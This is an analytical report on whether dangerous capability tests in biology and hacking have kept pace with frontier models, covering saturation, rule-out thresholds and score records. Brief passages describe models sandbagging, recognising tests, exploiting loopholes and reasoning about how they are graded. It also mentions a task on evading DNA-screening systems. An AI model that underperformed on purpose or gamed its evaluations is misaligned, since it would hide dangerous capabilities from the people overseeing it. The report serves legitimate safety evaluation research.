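# Have dangerous capability tests kept pace with frontier AI models?

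## What dangerous capability tests are meant to show

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most such tests concern biological weapons, hacking or the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most capable models (frontier models) run the tests before release, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run some of their own. Some tests are written quizzes, in others the model gets software tools and a long task, and others compare people who have the model's help with people who do not.

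Developers have tied decisions about safeguards to test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a published safety policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set one threshold (CBRN-3) at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set a higher one (CBRN-4) at substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Regulators have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice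 for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer can show that a model is below a tier only with a test that can still return a negative result.

Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. Testers use stand-in tasks, and they need an argument for why a model that fails those tasks would be safe in the real world.

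### The argument from inability

Dangerous capability tests are meant to show that a model is too weak to do certain dangerous things, and so cannot cause harm by doing them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave this argument a standard form. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the AI itself could cause unacceptable harm if every restriction were removed. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies. The developer trains the model specifically to do these tasks, and the model still fails. The conclusion follows only if the extra training draws out what the model can do, the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates.

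Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice problems in breaking into software. The safety claim holds if the model does not raise the less skilled attacker to the apprentice's level on those exercises. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot list kinds of attack that no one has yet seen, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those. They also observed that developers at the time largely based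 their safety assurances, explicitly or implicitly, on their models' inability to cause harm.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reduced the reasoning behind dangerous capability tests to two premises. The first is that if a model does not show a capability under test, it probably cannot cause harm through that capability. The second is that testers will see weaker precursor capabilities before a model acquires a dangerous one. The second premise is needed because models keep improving between rounds of tests, so a developer needs some warning before a model becomes dangerous.

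Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think both premises are weak. They point out against the first that a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's ability, since a model may fail because the testers did not find the right way to ask. Their best evidence comes from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Newer models show the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes an AI research task on which an experimental set-up more than doubled the model's performance under the standard set-up.

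The first premise also fails if testers overlook a route to harm, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can bring out a hidden skill if people can supply examples of it, which they can't do for a skill no human has. In 2024 sandbagging by a frontier model was mostly a theoretical worry, but models' ability to recognize tests has since become a practical one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

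The premise that precursors appear before the dangerous capability can fail in several ways. The dangerous capability may be only slightly harder than the precursor, so that a model goes from one to the other between two scheduled tests. The two may also appear together, for instance because another improvement produces both. Better elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to get a model's best performance) can also raise both at once, without new training.

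These objections matter more for some harms than for others. For misuse by people, testers need to find only what an attacker would find, and developers have advantages over most attackers. Anthropic, for example, tests versions of its models with the safeguards removed, gives them specialised tools, and reports the highest score any version reached on its automated biology tests. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle but deny that testers in 2024 were doing it well enough. A low score after a serious effort is therefore decent evidence of what amateurs could do with a model, but weaker evidence of what states could do, because they can spend heavily on elicitation of their own. The evidence is weakest for an AI system acting on its own initiative, because such a system might use abilities that no tester elicited.

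A low score can support the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Since 2025, developers have increasingly been unable to make this argument because their models score too high.

### Rule-out tests and rule-in tests

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is designed to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model misses a set score, the developer can conclude that it lacks the ability of concern. A rule-in test has a higher bar and is designed to identify a model that has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Even when a model passes a rule-in test, it is not automatically judged to have crossed the threshold, because the chief executive and a designated officer decide based on all the evidence.

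The long-form virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, test whether a model can complete the multi-step process of acquiring a dangerous virus. One task covers influenza and the other a SARS coronavirus. Each has a part on designing the workflow and a part on laboratory protocols, and the model must get every subtask right to succeed. A score below 50% rules out that the model has reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, while a score above 80% is evidence that it has. Between the two, Anthropic looks for further evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at the 80% mark on one task and above it on the other.

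A score above the lower line, such as 55%, does not show that a model is dangerous. Test-builders choose rule-out tasks that a dangerous model would need to manage, so failing them is evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a model that passes may still lack other abilities it would need. Similarly, a student who passes anatomy may still be years away from performing surgery. Anthropic makes the same point about its saturated biology tests, where high scores mean only that it "can no longer rule out certain capabilities" that a more dangerous model might need.

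An example with invented numbers shows how a test can become uninformative as models improve. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have the dangerous ability described by the threshold, and that 95 of those 100 pass the test. Suppose also that half of the 900 harmless models pass. Then 455 models fail, of which only 5 are dangerous, so a failing model has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A passing model has a 17% chance, which is some evidence of danger but far from proof. Now suppose all the models improve at biology until 95% of the harmless ones pass too. Of the 950 that pass, 95 are dangerous, or 10%. Of the 50 that fail, 5 are dangerous, also 10%. Because 10% of all the models are dangerous, neither passing nor failing is now evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

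A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it can no longer separate them or rule out a dangerous capability. Some tests never had a clear threshold. SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions about the unusual knowledge involved in engineering harmless organisms, and biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic expects a model that does badly on these questions to be no use for inventing a new weapon, but it cannot say what score would count as a pass, so it does not treat the test as strong evidence that a model lacks this ability.

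### What "keeping pace" can mean

In the plainest sense, a test has kept pace if models can still score meaningfully higher on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more likely to be. The sample covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it gives little more than a background rate for safety tests. A test can also stop ruling out dangerous capabilities long before models reach the maximum score. On the hardest version of SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test, which includes questions about images, human experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic uses that figure as its threshold. A model that scores 25% is above the threshold, so the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, even though the model missed three quarters of the marks.

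A test may instead have fallen behind because the threshold it addresses is no longer in question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the safeguards that its policy requires for a model able to help people with basic technical backgrounds. It was still an open question whether the model reached the higher threshold of being able to help a state programme, and the two cut-offs on the long-form virology tasks were never set for that threshold. Anthropic still ran some of its older tests on the model, mostly to compare it with earlier models.

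A test result must also arrive before a release decision to inform it. Trials with human participants and sessions with expert red teams take longer than automated tests, and for Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic ran them on a snapshot saved partway through the model's development. It inferred from similar scores on the automated tests that the snapshot was about as capable as the released version. That inference is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic describes its automated tests for the higher threshold as largely saturated, and two models that score near the maximum on a test can differ in ways the test doesn't measure.

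Few tests do well on all of these counts. An automated quiz can be finished in time for a release, but models may have been scoring near its maximum for a long time. A trial with twenty biologists can still help show whether a model has reached the threshold currently in question, and can leave plenty of room for higher scores, but it may have to use last month's model.

### How the dispute arose

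AI models have been making tests obsolete for years. TIME reports that researchers created SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, in 2019 because models had solved its predecessor within a year, and that models matched human performance on SuperGLUE within two years. This was only an inconvenience when the scores affected nothing but model rankings.

Whether tests keep pace with models became a safety question once policies relied on the tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that builds safety tests, named the problem in *The Evals Gap* in November 2024. It argued that rigorous safety claims could require more and better tests than were available. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and each test has to be more elaborate. Existing tests amounted to spot checks. In Apollo's experience, policymakers and companies overestimated how many good tests existed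 and underestimated how long a new one takes to build. Apollo said the gap was not inevitable and that money, people and time could close it. By contrast, Barnett and Thiergart argued a month later that more thorough testing cannot remove the basic limits.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* brought the argument to a wider audience in February 2025. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, said that developers implicitly relied on low scores to justify release, and that tests were saturating faster and faster. Models had reached human level in less than a year on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Chan said developers would then have to show that the AI cannot do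 dangerous things while they are watching it closely, which calls for tests of the safeguards. He thought the field was "not at all" ready for that.

Shlegeris was at least partly right. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. For that threshold, the argument from inability had stopped working when he predicted it would. These tests left open whether the models could actually give such help. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, was responding to this weakness when it called for harder tests that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks.

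The best-known statement of the complaint, and one of the least specific, is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, which says that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge on which frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year. That is a fast gain, but it does not measure how long a weapons or hacking test remains informative. By July 2026 the complaint was in the headline of Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), where Chan, by then a former METR researcher, was more concerned that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being tested.

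The natural way to check the claim for dangerous capability tests is to measure their useful life, which is the time from a test's release until a leading model passes the score below which the test could rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. That cutoff is 50% for the long-form virology tasks and 22.1% for SecureBio's multiple-choice test. The creative biology questions have no agreed cutoff, so they can show only a trend. Useful life also depends on where a developer sets the cutoff, which can change. In one trial, biologists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic first treated an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign, then lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. This gave the trial a longer useful life without any change to the task.

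## Score records of biology and chemistry tests

Most biology tests had a useful life that was either zero or impossible to determine. Leading models had often passed the experts' score before the test was publicly described, and in other cases nobody published the month in which a model crossed the cut-off. Between 2024 and 2026, test-builders moved from quiz questions to long tasks and then to design problems. The scores show that models did well on each new kind of test either immediately or within about a year.

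### From quiz questions to laboratory troubleshooting

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025) judge that its makers mainly wanted to help others develop ways of deleting such knowledge from a model, and that many of the questions resemble a science quiz. They wrote their analysis, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

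LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in July 2024, covers more of biologists' daily work: reading figures, handling DNA sequences, planning experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For the protocol questions, FutureHouse inserted an artificial error into a published protocol and asked the model to find it. Ho and Berg doubt that this measures much that is relevant to weapons, because real errors may look quite different and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

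LAB-Bench and WMDP were both largely saturated by June 2025. A model passes any sensible cut-off before it nears full marks, so LAB-Bench was useful for at most eleven months and WMDP for at most about a year and a half.

SecureBio wrote its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to be closer to real laboratory work. The questions are about fixing failed virology experiments and draw on practical know-how that people seldom write down. In the hardest version, the model must pick all the true statements from a list and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed about once in 32 tries.

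When SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic's cut-off is the experts' average, which o3 had already passed, so by that standard the VCT was never useful as a public test.

Anthropic accordingly called the VCT saturated in 2025. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best model was still getting more than half the questions wrong and they found it implausible that half the answer key was faulty. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. The test could no longer rule anything out, but its scores still distinguished between models for another year. Anthropic reports 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with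 a restricted release, reached 57.4%.

### Why scores near the top stop tracking progress

On the long-form virology tasks, where Anthropic takes the best of five attempts, some later models have scored lower than earlier ones. On the influenza task, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. On the SARS coronavirus task, the same three models scored 0.88, 0.912 and 0.90. Yet Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model to date. Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by almost nine percentage points on the VCT and by more than eleven on SecureBio's creative biology questions.

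The influenza scores are probably weak evidence of which model knows more biology. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.11 below the maximum, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.10 below Sonnet 4.5. With scores this close to the maximum, a few mistakes can outweigh a real difference in ability.

The way the score is calculated makes this worse. In the figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the total for each task matches the product of its two parts. Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 on designing the influenza sequence and 0.87 on the protocol, for a total of 0.77. A model that scores 0.95 on both parts gets 0.90, and one that scores 0.90 on both gets 0.81, so losing 0.05 on each part produces about the same gap as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may really be somewhat worse at this task, but five attempts are too few to be confident of it.

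None of this affects the question the tasks could originally be used to answer, because all these scores are far above the 50% line. Anthropic was already running the tasks on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and models must have crossed the line by the time of Sonnet 4.5, but the month is unclear. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic no longer uses the 50% line and instead calls a score notable if it is above 0.80. By that measure, Opus 4.8 falls short on influenza, while Sonnet 4.5, a much older model, passes comfortably.

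### The agentic and design tasks of 2026

Quizzes cannot measure how a model uses software tools, so SecureBio built tasks that require a finished piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. In one, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In another, it disguises the pieces so that DNA sellers' screening systems do not recognise them. In the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA. A program checks the result and gives partial credit.

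The experts in the comparison had a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. They averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on screening evasion and 20% on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 100% on the robot task. Only screening evasion, for which no one has published a method, left much room for higher scores. Gemini had the highest score on that task, 78%.

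The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage over experts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool, and some of the experts' lost marks came from coding errors. Between nine and thirteen people attempted each task, and their scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39% on screening evasion, well above the experts' average of 22%, but ranked only at the 54th percentile of the experts. So "better than experts" means better than most biologists who had to solve the problem by programming. Where models scored 100%, the test could not measure further improvement even with a fairer human comparison.

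Anthropic considers these tasks relevant mostly to known weapons. Its 2026 policy sets a CB-1 threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a CB-2 threshold for help with novel ones. The CB-2 threshold required new tests, and Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview introduced one, a sequence-modelling task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model gets a small set of measurements of how well various sequences perform some function, with almost no information about where they come from. It must predict how well other sequences will perform, then design new ones that perform better.

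This test has an unusually good expert baseline. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and the models get two hours of tool use and a powerful processor. Anthropic set a lower threshold at the 75th percentile of these people's scores and an upper threshold at their top score. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts at both prediction and design. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that its average was above the lower threshold. The lower threshold therefore could not rule anything out, even in its first published use, though the upper one still could.

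The RNA design task in the Opus 4.8 card appears to be the same test under another name, since Anthropic compares the results with those in earlier cards. Opus 4.8 predicted slightly better than Mythos Preview, with a rank correlation of 0.786 against 0.768 (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation). It did worse at design, missing the lower mark with an average of 10.06 for its best sequences, against 11.22 for Mythos Preview.

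Anthropic then applied a harder measure to the same attempts, scoring how well each model had ranked only the top 5% of sequences. Mythos Preview's correlation dropped to 0.214 and Opus 4.8's to -0.029, which is no better than chance. Opus 4.8 had beaten the 90th percentile of the human participants at ranking the whole set, but it could not tell the best sequences apart, which are the ones a designer needs to choose between. With the new measure, models have more room to improve on a nearly exhausted test, even though the task is unchanged, but no human scores exist for comparison.

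The Opus 4.8 card also has a test on adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapists use to deliver genes. Models predict which of 1,000 small changes to the virus's shell still allow it to package its genetic cargo. The score is the chance that a model ranks a working variant above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 by reasoning alone, and Mythos Preview scored 0.837. Every model from Opus 4.6 onward beat Anthropic's reference, a simple use of an existing protein model, so this benchmark too lagged the leading models when Anthropic published it. The test has no human baseline. Extra data did not always improve scores. Opus 4.8 fell to 0.746 when it had two public datasets on which to train its own model. Anthropic takes such results as a sign that models still have poor judgment on loosely defined scientific problems.

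| Test | In use since | Expert baseline or cut-off | Early leading score | Latest scores | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology, chemistry) | 2024 | – | – | Largely saturated, June 2025 | At most 18 months |
| LAB-Bench | July 2024 | – | – | Largely saturated, June 2025 | At most 11 months |
| VCT | April 2025 | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 47.0% (Opus 4.8), 57.4% (Mythos Preview) | None |
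| Long-form virology, influenza | By May 2025 | 50% and 80% cut-offs | 89% (Sonnet 4.5) | 77% (Opus 4.8), 81% (Mythos Preview) | Cannot be dated |
| Long-form virology, SARS | By May 2025 | 50% and 80% cut-offs | 88% (Sonnet 4.5) | 89% (Opus 4.8), 94% (Mythos Preview) | Cannot be dated |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 2025; paper 2026 | 33% | 96% (Sonnet 4) | 100% (Opus 4.6) | None after publication |
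| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | 2025; paper 2026 | 22% | 39% (Sonnet 4) | 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | None after publication |
| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot | 2025; paper 2026 | 20% | 93% (Opus 4) | 100% (Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | None after publication |
| RNA sequence design | Early 2026 | 75th percentile of 57 people | 11.22 (Mythos Preview) | 10.06 (Opus 4.8) | None for the lower mark |
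| AAV packaging | May 2026 | Protein-model reference | 0.837 (Mythos Preview) | 0.798 (Opus 4.8) | None |

The zeros in the table count useful life from publication, which is fair for outsiders but may understate how long the tests were useful to developers. Developers used the ABC-Bench tasks privately for about a year before the paper appeared, and the tasks may have been able to rule out dangerous capabilities early in that year.

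### What has left the public record

Developers stop publishing scores once a test no longer helps them. The Opus 4.6 card omits the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, because Anthropic judged that they could not rule a capability in or out. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included bioweapons knowledge questions and the LAB-Bench tasks. Neither is on the 2026 list of tests for the weapons thresholds, although Anthropic still reports the figure-reading part of LAB-Bench as a measure of general ability.

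The decision to drop these tests is easy to defend, because running a test that every new model passes takes time and gives the developer no new information. Anthropic also says the tests it dropped had played only a very limited part in earlier assessments. But dropping them makes the public record misleading. The tests that remain in a card are disproportionately those on which models could still improve, so someone who reads only the newest card will underestimate how many tests models already pass. The records for the dropped tests also end without a final score, so it is hard to tell when each test stopped being useful.

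Anthropic has also dropped tests for reasons other than saturation. Scores on SecureBio's creative biology questions were still rising, from 0.488 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.524 for Opus 4.5 and 0.603 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic left the questions out of its next major card because it considered that sessions with expert red teams had replaced them. In the same card, it dropped a set of computational biology tasks built with the company Faculty because of doubts about how the tasks were specified and scored. Only months earlier, Opus 4.6 had become the first model to pass the rule-out mark on all six tasks, a result that may partly reflect a scoring problem.

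Refusals have also left gaps in the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at screening evasion, even though Liu and colleagues had worded the task to hide its purpose. Refusal is desirable in a released model, but it leaves the public table without scores for some of the strongest models on the one ABC-Bench task where models still have room to improve. The paper's averages exclude refused attempts, so Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design is based on fewer than half of its attempts. Developers can avoid the problem by testing versions without safeguards, but outside testers usually don't have that option.

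There is hardly any record of chemistry tests. The chemical part of WMDP was a quiz, and Anthropic's cards have since included no chemistry test comparable to the VCT. In February 2026 Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on monitoring. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons later probed Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not repeat this for Opus 4.8, and instead inferred from the biology scores and an organic chemistry test that the model posed no greater chemical risk than Mythos Preview. The claim that tests fell behind is therefore almost entirely about biology.

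### What the public tests could show

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the published biology tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could interpret the results of only these tests, because their builders had published their methods and sample questions, and models had rapidly saturated most of them. Models mostly scored below experts on these tests in early 2023, but clearly above them two years later.

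The remaining tests were largely opaque. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, people without the model scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant added risk at a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%. The scale may have run past 100%, but the card did not explain it. Anthropic still disclosed more than any other developer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk cut-off for any test, and Ho and Berg found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Outsiders also could not compare companies, because developers rarely ran their private tests on each other's models.

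Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the same tests could no longer rule this out. These conclusions are consistent, since a high score on a rule-out test neither shows that a model is dangerous nor excludes it. Of the public tests, Ho and Berg gave most weight to the VCT, because it was hard and tested practical know-how directly relevant to viruses.

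Sceptics reply that even a full score on a written or computer-based test need not mean laboratory ability. Some of the necessary skills are manual and learned through practice. A would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials and a place to use them unnoticed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about the VCT and concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital rather than physical tasks. It calls for future tests to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, since a system that scores high on one may not do so on another.

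The objection is sound for novices at a laboratory bench, and trials with human participants test it directly. It is weaker when a machine does the handwork. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the instructions for a real laboratory robot. A person set up the equipment, told the model where everything was and passed back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better in the laboratory than in the computer simulation, so the computer score understated what it could do on this task. The gap probably arose because the model could submit unchecked code in the simulation, while faulty code would not run on the real robot. However, the task was a routine procedure with a commercial kit, far simpler than producing a virus.

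Ho and Berg only partly accept the objection. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as far more important than the other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to suitable laboratories. Physical trials would answer the sceptics better, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model.

### Faulty grading, leaked questions and shortcuts

A low score, which is supposed to be the informative kind, can also come from an error in the grading script. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its automatic grader for screening evasion had marked Mythos Preview down for a reasonable approach. In the published results, Mythos Preview evaded screening for none of ten pathogens, while the weaker Opus 4.8 did so for seven. Anyone who took these scores at face value would have ranked the two models in the wrong order and thought the stronger one harmless on this point. Anthropic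 does not use the test to decide on thresholds.

Contamination, by contrast, can inflate scores. If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. This risk grows as a public test ages, which is one reason to treat later scores on WMDP or LAB-Bench with caution. Anthropic stresses that the sequences and objectives in Dyno's tasks are unpublished and so cannot have leaked into training data, but this also means outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

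Models may also learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task well. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its answers would be graded. The effects on its behaviour seemed modest, and Anthropic did not link them to the biology scores, so the finding is more a reason to be cautious about future results than to revise existing ones.

### Where room remained in 2026

As of the May 2026 scores, models could still improve considerably on the VCT and on screening evasion. Anthropic's low-concern mark for screening evasion requires a model to evade at least one screening method for all ten pathogens, and Opus 4.8 did so for seven. But both tests address help with known weapons, and Anthropic already applies the safeguards for that threshold to its most capable models by default, so a higher score would change little. For the same reason, Anthropic chose to develop better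 CB-2 tests before repairing the older ones. It was still using the VCT in June 2026, when it published the card for Claude Mythos 5.

The automated tests for novel weapons that still left room for higher scores were the RNA design task, especially under its newer measures, and the AAV task. Anthropic describes each as an early indicator of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for developing such weapons. So even if a model matched the best of Dyno's 57 participants, that would not establish whether it could help develop one.

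New models have since come out faster than new tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports no known automated CB-2 test more recent than the RNA task, which it dates to the Opus 4.8 card of 28 May. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a further model. The successors to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview have at most as much room to improve on these tests as those two models had.

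## Score records of hacking tests

Hacking tests can come closer to the real act than biology tests can, because a model that breaks into a test computer does much the same work as one that breaks into a company's. A program can also check immediately whether the attack succeeded. Between 2024 and 2026, test-builders moved from staged puzzles to known flaws in real software, and then to cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Leading models took about a year and a half to exhaust the best-known set of puzzles, but they solved the hardest range the first time its builders used it.

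### Staged puzzles and known flaws

Cybench dates from August 2024 and contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With one attempt per challenge, the model solved 93% on average, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts per challenge, Opus 4.6 solved all 37.

CyberGym, from June 2025, tests whether a model can find and reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, given a general description of each. Anthropic gave its models one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, Opus 4.5 51.0% and Sonnet 4.5 29.8%.

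Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. Its summary lists the score of about 100% on Cybench beside the 66% on CyberGym, although the Cybench score allows 30 attempts and the CyberGym score only one.

The number of attempts greatly affects the score. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^30. This is 50% for *p* = 2.3% and 96% for *p* = 10%. A model that fails nine times out of ten therefore gets a nearly perfect score with 30 attempts, which leaves almost no room for the score to rise when later models are more reliable.

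Many attempts are better for ruling out an ability. A model with a 10% chance of success would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so 30 failures are fairly good evidence that it cannot do the task under those conditions. A single failure is hardly any evidence. The right number of attempts also depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can try as often as their budget allows, but an intruder in a company's network may lose access after one conspicuous mistake.

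Opus 4.6's comparable scores are 93% on Cybench and 66.6% on CyberGym. The CyberGym score is not enough to work out how the model would have done with 30 attempts at each task. If it had the same chance of solving every task, three attempts would have been enough to reach 96%. If it always solved the same two thirds of the tasks and never the rest, 30 attempts would still have given 66.6%. Measuring the 30-attempt score would have taken more than 45,000 runs.

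Opus 4.6's score of 66% on CyberGym does not justify calling the test saturated. The model missed about 500 tasks and beat its predecessor by more than 15 percentage points, so the test still separated models well. Nor had the test lost its ability to show that a model was below a capability threshold, because Anthropic's policy at the time set no such threshold for hacking and the test had no cut-off score.

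Anthropic's other challenges were closer to fully solved. In the five categories for which it gives counts, which include the Cybench tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 challenges with up to 30 attempts each. It missed two on breaking cryptography and two on exploiting insecure software on a remote server. All four must be challenges that Anthropic added to Cybench, since Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task. Anthropic considers the remote-server challenges effective for ruling out danger, because a model without those skills is unlikely to attack alone or to help experts much.

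In February 2026, Anthropic's statement was true of Cybench, nearly true of Anthropic's own challenges and wrong about CyberGym. It holds up better as a forecast. CyberGym scores had more than doubled between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic expected models to saturate the remaining tests as they had Cybench. A developer that needs months to build a replacement has reason to start before models saturate the old test.

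The scores also missed some of what Opus 4.6 could do. A week of testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software. Such a search has no answer key or maximum score. Anthropic's own testers also saw abilities they had expected only from later models, although Opus 4.6 still failed many of their hardest tasks.

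Armadin, a company that sells AI-driven attack testing, makes an even broader claim. Its co-founder David Slater told Axios, for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, he said, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Axios gives no scores, doesn't list the benchmarks and doesn't explain what "surpassed" means. Armadin also combined extra training with human expertise, so the result may reflect its staff's skill as much as the models' ability. The claim is a vendor's statement about its own product, and it is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.6's 66.6% on CyberGym a few months later, unless Armadin's agents were far better than that model. It is still a plausible example of how much specialised training can add to a standard score.

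Tests built on past flaws are especially prone to contamination, because descriptions of the flaws and their fixes are often public. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The gap may be partly due to memorization, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the two overall scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

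### How the UK institute measures time horizons

The fullest public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It sorts short, self-contained tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, and expert. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks.

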